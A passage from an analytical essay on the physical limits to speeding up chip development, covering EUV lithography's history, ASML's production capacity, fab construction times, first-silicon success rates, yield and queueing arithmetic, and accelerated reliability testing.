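A lack of money and coordination still delayed the work. ASML's prototype team was small because the company had decided to risk little money on it. ASML relied on outside suppliers for the light source until customers lost patience. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab* reports that Stefan Wurm, who worked on the American program, thought progress sped up in 2011 when ASML took more responsibility for the source. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to help pay for EUV research, and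 a year later ASML bought Cymer. Better analysis might have shown earlier that the source was the weak point and that one company should own it, but it would not necessarily have persuaded three competitors to help pay for the research.

Part of the delay came from physics that nobody had worked out. Through the 1990s many developers made EUV light from xenon, a clean gas, but xenon shines most strongly near 11 nanometers and converts less than 1% of the laser's energy into light at the required 13.5 nanometers. Physicists had known since the 1980s that tin shines at almost exactly the right wavelength, but they avoided it because it dirties the mirror. The main suppliers switched to tin only around 2002, when xenon could no longer meet the rising power target. Faster thinking could probably have shortened this delay by years, since the facts about tin were already in print. Keeping tin off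 the mirror was harder to work out on paper. In the early 2010s physicists still disagreed about whether simple tin droplets could ever give 250 watts, and they settled the question by running light sources.

Faster engineers should help most in design work. The successive laser designs for the source all used familiar kinds of lasers, amplifiers and mirrors, and a team that could think through a hundred arrangements in a day might have gone directly to the last one. Some of the experiments were also very quick. Fomenkov and colleagues plot conversion efficiency against the size of the tin target, using 1,500 consecutive pulses to show the variation. At 50,000 pulses a second, that many pulses take three hundredths of a second. With a working test source, an AI could have tried new pulse settings almost as fast as it could choose them.

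Building that test source took longer. To get past 100 watts, engineers had to make a new starting laser, stronger amplifiers and optics that could withstand the heat. VerWey counts 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers in one EUV machine, and ASML reportedly makes only 15% of the parts itself. Mirrors for the printing optics take months to produce. Some materials that machine builders had always used give off gases in a vacuum that dirty the mirrors, so suppliers had to find replacements and new ways to clean them. An AI could choose better materials or improve a supplier's planning, but polishing and coating a mirror would still take time.

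Lifetime tests of the machine's parts were slow, as they are in chip qualification, although engineers can run a part under harsher conditions and extrapolate. Chipmakers had tests of their own. They had to develop masks, resists and design software to go with the machine, and Benschop describes a constant exchange in which the results for one changed the requirements for the others. They could begin this work long before the machine was ready. The weak 10-watt sources let them start five to seven years before production machines arrived, so some of the wait for a stronger source cost less than it seems to. (How much of this work had to happen on real wafers is a question for a later section.)

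For two periods, the published histories don't give enough detail to separate the time spent thinking from the time spent on everything else. The first is 2001 to 2006, when ASML's small team was designing the prototype while waiting for new parts and working within a limited budget. Hofman gives the dates when the team began and when the prototype shipped, but doesn't describe the months between. The second is 2010 to 2017, when engineers struggled to raise source power. Fomenkov and colleagues date each result, but don't say how long the team spent designing an amplifier, waiting for it, or getting it to run.

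The uncertainty matters because the second period takes up about half of the 13 years. If the engineers spent half of that period on design and analysis, and nothing else could proceed until that work was done, instant thinking would have saved more than three years. If they spent a fifth of it that way, instant thinking would have saved about sixteen months. Either saving would have been valuable to ASML but would not have cut development from decades to months.

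### High-NA EUV

ASML's next machine shows what happens when most of the hard problems already have solutions. The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print follows a simple rule:

feature size = k × wavelength / NA

NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide an angle of light the optics gather, and k depends on the mask, the resist and the rest of the process. Earlier EUV machines have an NA of 0.33 and High-NA machines have 0.55. Both use the same wavelength, so at the same k, the features High-NA machines print are 0.33 / 0.55, or 60%, as large.

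High-NA machines still make light from tin and still need a vacuum and mirrors. The main change is in the optics, which Benschop says differ so much from the old ones that the companies had to invent new ways to make and measure them.

In 2022, ASML planned to ship the first High-NA machines at the end of 2023 and expected volume production in 2025. ASML and Intel finished assembling the first commercial machine at Intel's research site in Oregon in 2024. In July 2026, ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) that Intel was using the technology in volume production, on certain layers of some of its Panther Lake processors. This was about a year later than planned, but only about two years after the first machine was in place, compared with nine years for the original EUV machines.

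However, Intel's chips did not depend on the new machine. The company has qualified the same layers on both kinds of EUV machine, and the High-NA version matches the older one in yield. The new machine gives Intel extra output and practice, but the smaller features that justify its price will come with later processes. The two years also exclude all the work on the optics before the first delivery.

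Even so, Intel learned quickly. Intel and ASML (2026) reported that by September 2026 Intel had processed more than a million wafers with High-NA, including test and research wafers. In the first round of EUV, the 14 development machines then in the field did not reach a combined total of a million exposed wafers until 2017. Engineers can run many more experiments on a machine that prints at full speed from the start than they could on the slow 10-watt machines of 2011.

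Other chipmakers are waiting longer, most of them because of the cost. Samsung plans to use High-NA for volume production of memory chips by 2028, according to a joint announcement with ASML (2026). Comptoir du Hardware's *Le High-NA EUV, pas avant 2030 pour Samsung* (2026) reports that Samsung will probably wait until at least 2030 to use it for the processors it makes for other companies. TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI chips, will start in 2030, according to its announcement with ASML (2026). A High-NA machine costs about $400 million, roughly twice as much as the older kind, and TSMC believes it can keep improving its chips with the machines it has. When TSMC presented two new processes without High-NA in spring 2026, one of its executives described the choice as a strength of the company's research, according to Techzine's *ASML expects first High-NA EUV-based chips within a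 few months* (2026). If AI helps TSMC's engineers get more out of the older machines, the company might put off High-NA even longer.

High-NA machines make large AI chips harder to print. Their new optics shrink the mask's pattern more in one direction than the other, so with today's 6-inch masks each exposure covers only half the usual area. OpenAI's Jalapeño uses a piece of silicon about as large as the full area. To print such a chip with High-NA, a fab would have to join two exposures precisely, or the designers would have to divide the chip. A mask twice as long would solve this, but the industry would need new equipment to make, inspect and carry it. TSMC and ASML aim for a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. They already know the mask's dimensions, so most of the seven years until production will be spent building the equipment and getting many suppliers to agree on it.

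### China's prototype

American pressure and Dutch export controls prevent China from buying an EUV machine, so it is trying to build one. Its engineers know that the machine can work, and some of them used to build it. If ASML had taken so long mainly because it had to work out how to make the machine, China ought to be much faster.

*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. The report relies on two people with knowledge of the project, who said the machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

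The team included former ASML engineers, some working under false names, and the sources said the job would have been nearly impossible without them. It took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand. About a hundred recent graduates took apart and reassembled lithography components while a camera filmed each desk. Despite this help, the team failed to match the size of ASML's machine and built a much larger one to get more power. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor.

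How much time China saved depends on where one starts counting. Its prototype came six years into a national push for chip self-sufficiency. The field as a whole needed twenty years to get from Kinoshita's images in 1986 to ASML's first delivered demonstration machines, so by that measure China may have saved more than a decade. ASML delivered those machines nine years after starting its program in 1997, which would cut the saving to three years. There may be no saving at all if the comparison is with ASML's first working prototype, which the company told Reuters it built in 2001, four years into the program. According to Hofman, ASML did not assign its prototype team until that year, so the two accounts probably refer to different machines.

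The advantage is even harder to see after the prototype stage. The Albany team made test chips two years after ASML shipped its demonstration machine. China aims to go from prototype to working chips in three to five years, although a "working chip" may be a stricter standard than a test chip. Reuters' sources mainly blame the optics. The Chinese team has struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's, and its home-made optical system still needs a lot of refinement. Its engineers may know what a mirror must do but lack the equipment and practice to make one.

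In autumn 2026 the Chinese startup Langdao Silex showed a light source with a claimed output of more than 15 watts, and said it would need another three to five years to bring the technology to market. Tom's Hardware notes that the company did not switch the source on at the exhibition and probably measures its power at the plasma. If the source loses the same share of its light as Cymer's did in 2011, 15 watts at the plasma would leave two or three at the intermediate focus. A second startup, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November for a source with a different kind of laser and a collector made of many small mirrors. According to the Russian news report *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), its founder says the prototype can already help to inspect chips and develop resists. Neither company has a complete lithography machine.

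The Shenzhen prototype had not made a working chip by October 2026, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. The South Korean experts it cites doubt that China can build a commercially viable machine within a decade. They expect the hardest part to be getting the source, optics and other parts to run together reliably. Their estimate does not rule out a first working chip in 2030, since ASML needed eleven years to get from test chips to a product.

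China's case can't isolate the value of knowledge. Export controls keep it from buying the best parts, so its work is slower than an AI company's would be with access to Zeiss and the other suppliers. But China has thousands of engineers, government money and real ASML components to copy. It also has designs that others have already proved, which an AI inventing a new kind of machine would not have. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that a Chinese machine is certainly feasible and that only the timing is in question.

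## How fast can proven machines and chip factories be added?

Standard EUV machines are a proven design that fabs have used in volume production since 2019. A chipmaker that orders one still waits more than a year for delivery, according to Jacob in *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*. The fab then has to install and qualify the machine, and may have to build space for it first.

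### From order to working machine

The first delay in adding machines is making their parts. Mirrors take months to polish and coat, so ASML and its suppliers have to invest in making the slowest parts before they know how many machines customers will want.

In 2025 ASML underestimated demand for immersion machines, the most advanced of the older 193-nanometer kind, which print through a thin film of water. Finance chief Roger Dassen explains in StatementDog's transcript of ASML's July call with analysts, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), that the company had asked Zeiss to prepare for far fewer machines than it turned out to need. Output was therefore low in the first half of 2026. ASML expected to catch up in the second half and ship about 130 for the year, the same as in 2025. The wrong forecast delayed output by about six months, even though ASML's engineers had been building immersion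 machines for two decades.

ASML assembles each machine in a cabin, an enclosed bay in its clean room. Jacobs points out in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* that a single missing part can stall final assembly. The stalled machine may also keep the next one out of the cabin. After testing the machine, ASML takes it apart into large modules and ships them to the customer's fab, where ASML's engineers put them back together.

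The fab's engineers must then show that the new machine prints the same patterns in the same places as the fab's other machines. This should be much quicker for another copy of a familiar machine than it was for High-NA, which took Intel about two years from the first assembled machine to volume production. ASML helps by making successive standard models match in image quality and alignment. On the July call, ASML said a fab can mix two such models on one process, and the only noticeable difference will be that the newer one is faster.

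### The shortfall

In July, ASML (2026) expected to ship about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to increase capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 85 machines, and was investigating another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. According to Jacobs, an earlier plan for 60 machines was 36% above 2025, which implies that ASML sold about 44 that year. Growing from 44 to 110 in three years would take growth of 36% a year, or a doubling about every two and a quarter years.

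By October ASML thought this would be too slow. Six months earlier, chief executive Christophe Fouquet had told shareholders that the company would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means." In *ASML Holding NV* (2026), the transcript of a results interview, he says the two 30% increases won't meet demand. The company expects to fall short in 2027 and 2028. It is looking at adding perhaps a dozen machines to the 110, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

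TSMC, ASML's largest customer, said in July that it did not expect an equipment shortage to hold back its expansion. TSMC said this three months before ASML's warning, but both companies could still be right if TSMC ordered early and the shortage mainly affects other buyers.

Reuters' *Analysis-ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* reports that ASML broke ground on a new plant in Eindhoven in September 2026, but the first phase won't be ready until 2029. ASML says it can make both 30% increases in its existing clean rooms.

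### From 22 weeks to 15 or 16

ASML can get more machines out of the same clean rooms by building each one faster. In July, Dassen told journalists that an EUV machine had taken about 22 weeks to build "a few quarters ago" and that ASML was working toward 15 or 16, as ANP's *ASML breidt productiecapaciteit uit om aan grote vraag te voldoen* reports. Build time runs from the start of production in the clean rooms until the finished machine ships. ASML had not said it had reached the lower figure.

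If clean-room space is the limit, output depends on the number of cabins and how long each machine occupies one:

machines per year = cabins × 52 / weeks per machine

Cutting the build time from 22 weeks to 16 would let the same number of cabins produce 1.38 times as many machines (22/16), and cutting it to 15 weeks would let them produce 1.47 times as many. Both figures assume that parts arrive on time and no cabin stands empty.

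The table shows how many machines ASML would need to have under construction at any moment to reach each year's output.

| Year | Standard EUV machines | Under construction, at 22 weeks each | Under construction, at 15½ weeks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 44 | 19 | 13 |
| 2026 | about 65 | 28 | 19 |
| 2027 | about 85 | 36 | 25 |
| 2028 | 110 | 47 | 33 |

At 22 weeks each, the 2025 output would have filled 19 cabins. At the faster pace, those 19 cabins could turn out the 65 machines planned for 2026, but not the 85 planned for 2027. The whole improvement is worth about one year of ASML's recent growth, and the company can't repeat it many times. (The counts are rough, since Dassen didn't say exactly when the 22 weeks applied.)

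To build 110 machines a year, ASML would need about 33 under construction at once, 14 more than in 2025. Some cabins may have been empty that year. Others held prototypes and research machines, which Dassen says ASML is moving out so that every cabin can be used for production, though he doesn't say where they will go. If the move interrupts work on them, ASML will sell more of today's machines but develop the next ones more slowly.

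Customers gain less from the shorter build than ASML does. Six or seven weeks is a small part of a wait that lasts more than a year, and even the old 22-week build took up less than half of it. Most of the wait comes before assembly, while suppliers make the parts and the order is in the queue. Higher output should shorten the queue unless new orders lengthen it again.

### Which tests are necessary?

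Dassen told the journalists that much of ASML's work in the factory is testing. He thought ASML could trim the test protocols without lowering quality, and the company was discussing this with its customers. He didn't say how many of the six or seven weeks would come from shorter testing and how many from faster assembly.

If hundreds of machines in a row have passed a test, ASML can probably drop it with little risk. Other tests do find faults, and if ASML skips one of those, the customer finds the fault instead, in a fab where an idle EUV machine can hold up every wafer that needs it. This is presumably why ASML is asking its customers before dropping tests.

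ASML shortened its factory tests during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022. It offered "fast shipments," skipping some of the testing at the factory and doing the final tests at the customer's site. This freed space at ASML and let customers start using their machines earlier, but much of the testing still had to be done after delivery. ASML also had to wait longer to count the sales as revenue.

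The machines that ASML builds in 15 or 16 weeks will provide better evidence. If they start up as smoothly as the older ones and break down no more often, the tests that ASML dropped were unnecessary. Even then, ASML may have been sensible to run those tests at first, because it could not have known which ones to drop until it had built and run many machines. AI might find the useless tests sooner by searching the records of past machines. A new kind of machine would have no such records, so its maker would have good reason to start with the long protocol again.

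### More wafers from each machine

Chipmakers can also print more wafers without waiting for more machines. ASML's current standard model prints 230 wafers an hour, and a model due in small numbers in 2027 will print 260. Dassen estimates that the 30% increase in machines for 2027 will give customers about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments did, because ASML is shipping more of its faster models.

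Upgrades to machines already in fabs take effect soonest, because those machines already have floor space and power. Many upgrades are mainly software, as Dassen says in the video interview that ASML (2026) published with its July results, so the machine doesn't have to stop for long. Engineers can therefore improve physical production nearly as fast as they can improve software, which is unusual. Chipmakers have been buying upgrades faster than ASML expected.

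But the gains are limited, with the step from 230 to 260 wafers an hour adding 13%. Jacobs reports that ASML is developing stronger light sources to increase output further, and that these will take years to deploy fully. Other equipment also has to keep up. The newest version of ASML's YieldStar, a machine that measures how accurately one layer lines up with the next, is 60% faster than the previous one. Fouquet says that without such gains, measurement would become a bottleneck too.

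### Building the fab

A new lithography machine needs a clean room and a power supply. In 2026 many chipmakers were short of clean rooms, which is one reason they wanted upgrades so badly. Building a new fab takes years, and the time varies a good deal by country.

TSMC broke ground on Fab 18 in Taiwan in January 2018 and was making 5-nanometer chips there in volume by spring 2020, a little over two years later. Its first fab in Arizona, which makes 4-nanometer chips, took about three and a half years, from spring 2021 to the end of 2024, even though it uses a closely related process. In Kumamoto, Japan, TSMC and its partners took two years and eight months, from April 2022 to December 2024, although that fab makes older and simpler kinds of chips.

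In Arizona, much of the extra time came after the building was ready for equipment. The first machines arrived in December 2022, about 20 months after construction began, and volume production started some two years later. The Kumamoto fab opened 22 months after construction began and started volume production only ten months later. The arrival of machines and the opening of a fab are different milestones, but the comparison suggests that construction took about as long in both places, while installing the machines and getting the process to run took much longer in Arizona.

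In 2023, TSMC similarly blamed a shortage of workers who knew how to install equipment in an advanced fab, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, later also complained about permits and local building rules. In Taiwan, TSMC builds close to its existing fabs, often with contractors who have just finished the previous one.

Arizona could have more trained installers and faster permits, since these obstacles are not physical in the way a wafer's time in the fab is. TSMC's later fabs there should also benefit from what the first crew learned. Building each fab at the Taiwanese pace would save over a year, but pouring concrete, connecting machines and tuning the process would still take about two years, even for a company that has done it many times.

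### What money and urgency can speed up

ASML made €5 billion in net profit between July and September 2026. Dassen said in October that it had finished negotiating higher prices with its key customers, and some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030. Money has helped ASML raise output by almost half in a year, clear cabins and sell upgrades, but it doesn't seem able to end the shortage quickly. ASML still expects one in 2027 and 2028, and the new campus won't open before 2029.

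The tightest limit seems to be ASML's own ability to assemble machines, since Fouquet said in October that suppliers, including Zeiss, were not holding the company back. Hiring more people might help, but Jacobs reports that ASML has struggled to find enough workers in the Netherlands. Even with enough workers, it would soon need more clean-room space. Getting from groundbreaking to the first phase takes roughly three years, so ASML would have had to start building the Eindhoven campus in 2024 to open it in 2027.

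It had good reasons not to, since demand for chips rises and falls and a large empty factory would have been expensive. ASML had warned of a possible slowdown before AI orders surged. The boom could still end early. Janardan Menon, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies quoted in Khaleej Times, says that doubts about very high expectations for 2028 and 2029 have already pulled down ASML's share price.

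So ASML's wait for new space includes the years before anyone was confident enough to build, as well as the construction time. Faster decisions could shorten only the years before construction. Customers can make those decisions easier by taking on some of the risk, and ASML now asks them for down payments that Dassen calls "enough to hurt" if they cancel. But ASML is holding off on orders for 2029 and 2030, partly because it is still assessing how many machines it can build.

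## What can only be learned by making and testing real chips?

Even when a fab is fully running, nobody can be certain a new chip works until the fab has made one. The company also has to find out what share of the copies work and whether those will last for years in a data center.

### How often the first chips work

In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of engineers working on conventional chips (as opposed to reprogrammable FPGAs) reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first version did not have to be revised and remade before production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens EDA, which sells software for designing and checking chips, has run the survey with the Wilson Research Group since 2007.

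Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on conventional chips. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is 16 people. In a sample of 320, chance could easily move the result by two percentage points but is very unlikely to move it by nine.

Who answered the survey is a bigger worry. Until 2022 Siemens recruited from industry lists, including members of its own training site. Since 2024 it has used a sample provider that screens people for relevant experience, and Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against comparing exact figures across the change. However, Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*, on the 2024 edition, describes a random sample from several industry lists. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Harry Foster, who leads the study, put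 the historical rate of first-time success at about 30%, followed by 24% and then 14%. The drop from 14% to 5% therefore has better support than the longer slide from 30%. Many of the 2026 participants work on processors and AI chips, which are among the hardest to get right, so the 5% may describe AI chips better than chips in general. Siemens also sells tools for catching these faults, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

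A first chip can be useful even if it is among the 95% that don't count as successes. OpenAI's first Jalapeño chips ran real software while a fab was already making an improved version. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another maker of design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A company that has budgeted for a respin may do better to send the design out early and find the remaining faults on a real chip. Matt Graham of Cadence, which also makes design software, described chipmakers that had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough people to match. Part of the decline in the success rate may therefore come from haste, or from a sensible choice to test on silicon.

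### What the checks miss

Logic errors are still a major cause of respins. Siemens also lists firmware, security, power, timing and other faults, without giving percentages. Many logic errors come from mistakes in thinking or communication. Schirrmeister read the 2024 survey as tracing 70% of respins to design errors that followed changes in the specification. A team that misunderstands the specification can verify a chip perfectly against the wrong requirements. A more careful engineer, human or AI, could catch that kind of error without making a wafer.

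Other faults are harder to find in advance. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a product can still fail under real operating conditions even when every block of the chip is correct, every mathematical proof passes and the software starts up on an emulator. One reason is that emulators are much slower than real chips. An emulator that runs a design at a million clock ticks per second needs 33 minutes to reproduce one second of a 2-gigahertz chip's operation. It would take about five and a half years to reach a fault that shows up once a day on the real chip, unless an engineer already knew which conditions to set up.

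A model of the logic also leaves out most of the physics. When thousands of computing cores start work at once, the supply voltage dips and some circuits slow down. A signal may then arrive after the clock tick it was supposed to meet. Engineers model power and timing separately, but they have to guess which workloads will be the worst.

In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster estimates that a set of masks for a 3-nanometer chip costs tens of millions of dollars, and writes that a company can lose an entire product cycle to one respin. He thinks the risk is greatest for companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, because they lack the experience of traditional chipmakers.

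### Nvidia's Blackwell

Experience doesn't prevent every fault. Nvidia unveiled Blackwell, the generation of AI chips before Rubin, in March 2024 and planned to start shipping it in the second quarter of its financial year. In early August the news site The Information reported that a manufacturing partner had found a design flaw "unusually late" in production, according to SiliconANGLE's *Design flaw discovery set to delay launch of Nvidia’s new Blackwell GPUs* (2024).

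Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later confirmed the flaw. TechCentral reports that he called the chip "functional" but said too few copies worked, and that this was "100% Nvidia's fault." Nvidia changed the chip's mask to raise the yield. According to Quartz's summary of a call with analysts, Huang said the company made no functional changes. Even perfect functional verification would therefore have missed the problem. Nvidia hasn't explained the flaw in enough detail to show whether a better physical model of the layout would have caught it.

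The delay was three months or more, according to two unnamed people cited by The Information, whose report Wong (2024) relayed in *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more*. Nvidia's own dates are less clear. Its finance chief says in The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4* that the company sent samples to customers in the second quarter and scheduled the production ramp to start in the fourth. Fortune (2024) notes that shipping in the fourth quarter still met an earlier promise to ship in the second half of the year, though only at the late end.

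A wafer spends about three months in a fab. If a fault is in the upper wiring, a fab that has kept half-finished wafers in stock can run only the remaining layers with new masks. If the fault is in the transistors, which are made first, the fab has to start again with bare silicon.

Blackwell's trouble fits a wider pattern. Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that yield and reliability faults were becoming more common causes of respins in the 2024 survey, while logic errors were stable or declining.

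### How one step spoils another

A process with hundreds of steps needs each of them to be almost perfect. Suppose there are 500 steps and each ruins one chip in a thousand, independently of the others:

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

Only 61% of the chips work. If each step ruins one chip in ten thousand, the yield is 95%.

Large chips have it worse, because a speck of dirt in the wrong place can kill a whole chip. If such defects land at random, with *D* of them per square centimeter on average, the share of chips of area *A* that escape is

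yield = e^(−A × D)

On a wafer with one defect per ten square centimeters, a phone chip of one square centimeter has a yield of 90%. An AI chip of eight square centimeters, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, has a yield of 45%. Designers can recover some of the loss by including spare cores, as OpenAI did.

Both formulas assume that faults are independent, but in a real fab one step can spoil another. Suppose a machine deposits an insulating film slightly too thick near the edge of the wafer. The film passes its measurement. Many steps later, a polishing machine flattens the wafer but leaves the edge a little high. A lithography machine then prints a layer of wiring slightly out of focus at the edge, and two wires touch. Nobody detects the short circuit until a tester applies a voltage, and the engineer who finds dead chips around the edge has to consider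 hundreds of steps as possible causes. A process with 500 steps has 124,750 possible pairs of steps, not counting the combinations of three that could cause a fault together.

AI could save a lot of time in finding the cause of a fault. If the fab has kept its measurements, software can compare the histories of good and bad wafers much faster than a team of engineers can. But the engineers must still try the fix on new wafers, because finished ones can't go back to the deposition machine. If a fab spreads 500 steps evenly over 90 days, and a fault caused at step 100 becomes visible at step 400, the engineers must wait 54 days to find out whether the fix worked.

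Engineers shorten this wait with partial runs, in which a test wafer goes through only the steps they suspect. A run that builds just two layers of wiring can produce results within days. But a partial run can't reveal a problem with a step they left out, so they still need complete wafers to find interactions they didn't expect.

### Where the 90 days go

Fabs rarely publish how a wafer's time splits between processing and waiting, so suppose that a wafer with a 90-day cycle time spends 30 days in machines and 60 in queues. A basic result from queueing theory gives the average wait at a machine:

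wait = processing time × u / (2 × (1 − u))

Here *u* is the share of time the machine is busy. The formula assumes one machine per step, a fixed processing time and wafers that arrive at random. At *u* = 80% the wait is twice the processing time, which gives the 60 days. As *u* approaches 100%, the wait grows without limit, because the machine has too little spare time to clear a backlog.

Wafers travel in lots, usually of 25, and a fab can give priority to an urgent lot, called a hot lot. A hot lot goes to the front of every queue and waits only for the machine to finish the lot already inside, which on average takes *u*/2 of the processing time. The table applies both rules to a wafer that needs 30 days of processing, assuming that very few lots have priority.

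| Machines busy | Cycle time, ordinary lot | Cycle time, hot lot |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 days | 38 days |
| 80% | 90 days | 42 days |
| 90% | 165 days | 44 days |
| 95% | 315 days | 44 days |

Real fabs have several machines for most steps, which shortens the queues and lets them keep their machines busier than the table suggests. Breakdowns and uneven arrivals lengthen the queues again. Still, the table shows why a company in a hurry would pay for priority, and why a hot lot's wait depends so little on how full the fab is.

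Giving some lots priority delays the rest. If a tenth of the lots in the 80% fab are hot, they take 43 days and the ordinary ones take 95. If half are hot, they take 50 days and the ordinary ones take 130. The average stays at 90 days in both cases because moving one lot forward in a queue moves others back.

A company could shorten the wait for all its test wafers by running a fab half empty. This would be expensive, particularly while ASML can't make enough lithography machines to meet demand, and it would stop helping once the queues were gone. If processing takes 30 days of a 90-day cycle, as assumed here, removing every queue would make wafers three times as fast. This gives a rough estimate of the limit that Yudkowsky's equations left unspecified, but only for this stage of chip development.

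The 30 days could shrink too. Most lithography machines and many other tools handle one wafer at a time, so each wafer in a lot waits for the other 24. An EUV machine that prints 230 wafers an hour needs six and a half minutes for a full lot but 16 seconds for a single wafer. If a fab sent test wafers through alone, it could cut much of what counts as processing time. It would save less at the furnaces, which heat many wafers together for hours. A commercial fab earns money from output, so it has little reason to work this way, but a fab that AI engineers used mainly for experiments might do so.

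Chipmakers don't publish how many rounds of wafers a new process needs. Engineers have typically taken one to two years to bring a leading process up to a good yield. That is enough time for four to eight consecutive 90-day rounds, or about nine to seventeen if all are 42-day hot lots. In practice the rounds overlap, since engineers start new wafers continually. They can apply what they learn to any wafer that hasn't yet reached the relevant step, so they learn about late steps faster than early ones.

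### Faults that appear only in volume

A trial run can be too small to reveal a rare fault. A 25-wafer lot with 60 large chips on each wafer contains 1,500 chips. If a fault affects one chip in 10,000, the lot has only a 14% chance of containing even one example. A fab that finishes 3,000 such wafers a day makes 180,000 chips, and about 18 of them will have the fault. One such fault hardly matters, but if there were five hundred different ones, the fab would lose about 5% of its output.

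Running more test wafers would reveal rare faults sooner, but some faults take time to develop, however many wafers the fab starts at once. Residue builds up on the walls of an etching machine with each wafer until flakes fall off, and a trial on a freshly cleaned machine won't reveal this. Polishing pads also wear down, and machines drift out of adjustment.

Volume production also brings more combinations of machines. A small trial may use the same machine each time for a given step, while a busy fab sends each lot to whichever machine is free. If ten important steps have five machines each, a lot can take nearly ten million routes. Two machines that are both within their limits can still produce bad chips when a wafer goes through one after the other. Chipmakers reduce the number of bad pairs by matching their machines closely, but they find the remaining ones by running wafers.

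### Nine years of use in six weeks

Chipmakers cannot wait nine years to see whether a chip lasts that long, so during qualification engineers age samples faster, usually by heating them.

Heat works because many kinds of wear start with atoms moving out of place. In a thin wire, for example, the current slowly pushes metal atoms along until a gap opens. An atom needs a certain amount of energy to leave its position, called the activation energy, Ea. Random thermal motion occasionally supplies that much, and does so more often when the chip is hot. The Arrhenius equation, which chemists use for the speed of reactions, says that the rate is proportional to exp(−Ea / kT), where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 0.00008617 electronvolts per kelvin. Dividing the rate in the test by the rate in normal use gives the acceleration factor:

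AF = exp[(Ea/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]

Suppose the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts (eV), the chip normally runs at 55 °C (328 K) and the test runs at 125 °C (398 K). Ea/k is then about 8,120 K and 1/328 − 1/398 is about 0.000536, so the exponent is 4.35 and AF is about 78. A test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, is therefore equivalent to about 78,000 hours of use, which is almost nine years.

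The result depends heavily on the inputs. The table gives the length of normal use that 1,000 hours at 125 °C represents.

| Activation energy | Chip runs at 55 °C | Chip runs at 85 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 9 months | 4 months |
| 0.5 eV | 2.6 years | 7 months |
| 0.7 eV | 8.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 0.9 eV | 31 years | 2.1 years |

At 0.7 eV, the same six-week test covers little more than a year of use if an AI chip runs at 85 °C. Covering nine years would take about 11 months. Engineers could raise the test temperature to 150 °C and finish in 100 days, but packaging materials may then soften or crack in ways they never would in a data center. Engineers also raise the voltage, which speeds up some kinds of wear further, but too much voltage destroys healthy chips.

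If 231 chips all survive the 1,000-hour test, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 3,100 chips would fail in an installation of 240,000, roughly the size of the order OpenAI was reportedly discussing for Jalapeño. Testing ten times as many chips would narrow the uncertainty about tenfold, but the test would still take six weeks.

### Failures that nobody has modeled

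The formula works only if engineers know the activation energy. To measure it, they run samples at several temperatures, wait for failures, and see how much sooner the hotter ones fail. They have to measure it separately for each failure mechanism, so they can't measure it for one they have never seen.

The test can completely miss a failure mechanism that hardly responds to heat. With an activation energy of 0.1 eV, the acceleration factor (AF) is only 1.9, so a chip that passes 1,000 hours at 125 °C has shown that it can survive about eleven weeks at 55 °C, while the engineers may believe they have covered nine years. Some wear also comes from changes in temperature. A chip and its package expand by different amounts each time they warm up, which slowly cracks the joints between them, but a chip in an oven at a steady 125 °C doesn't go through those cycles. Chipmakers know about this mechanism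 and test for it separately by repeatedly heating and cooling samples, but they have no such test for a mechanism they don't know about.

Some of Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors became unstable after months of use. In September 2024, almost two years after the first of these chips went on sale, Intel traced the problem to a clock circuit that aged too quickly under high voltage and temperature. Intel knew that voltage and heat age circuits, but its tests before launch had not revealed the combination that occurred in customers' computers.

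A new chip on an established process carries less of this risk, because the fab has years of failure data on the same transistors and wires. A new process may use materials that have never been through years of use in any product. Physicists can propose ways such a material might fail and calculate an activation energy for each, and AI could help them consider many more possibilities before the first test. They would then know which stresses to apply, and might avoid a second or third round of testing. But even a well-chosen test can only show that a sample resists the failures someone thought of, so chipmakers keep collecting failure data long after the chips are in use.

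## How much physical testing can simulation replace?

Engineers can skip a physical test if a calculation would reliably give the same answer. They must know the governing physics, have measured the values that go into the equations, and have enough computing power to solve them. Working out the physics and making the measurements takes calendar time, as Kelly warned.

### Which steps in chip-making can engineers calculate?

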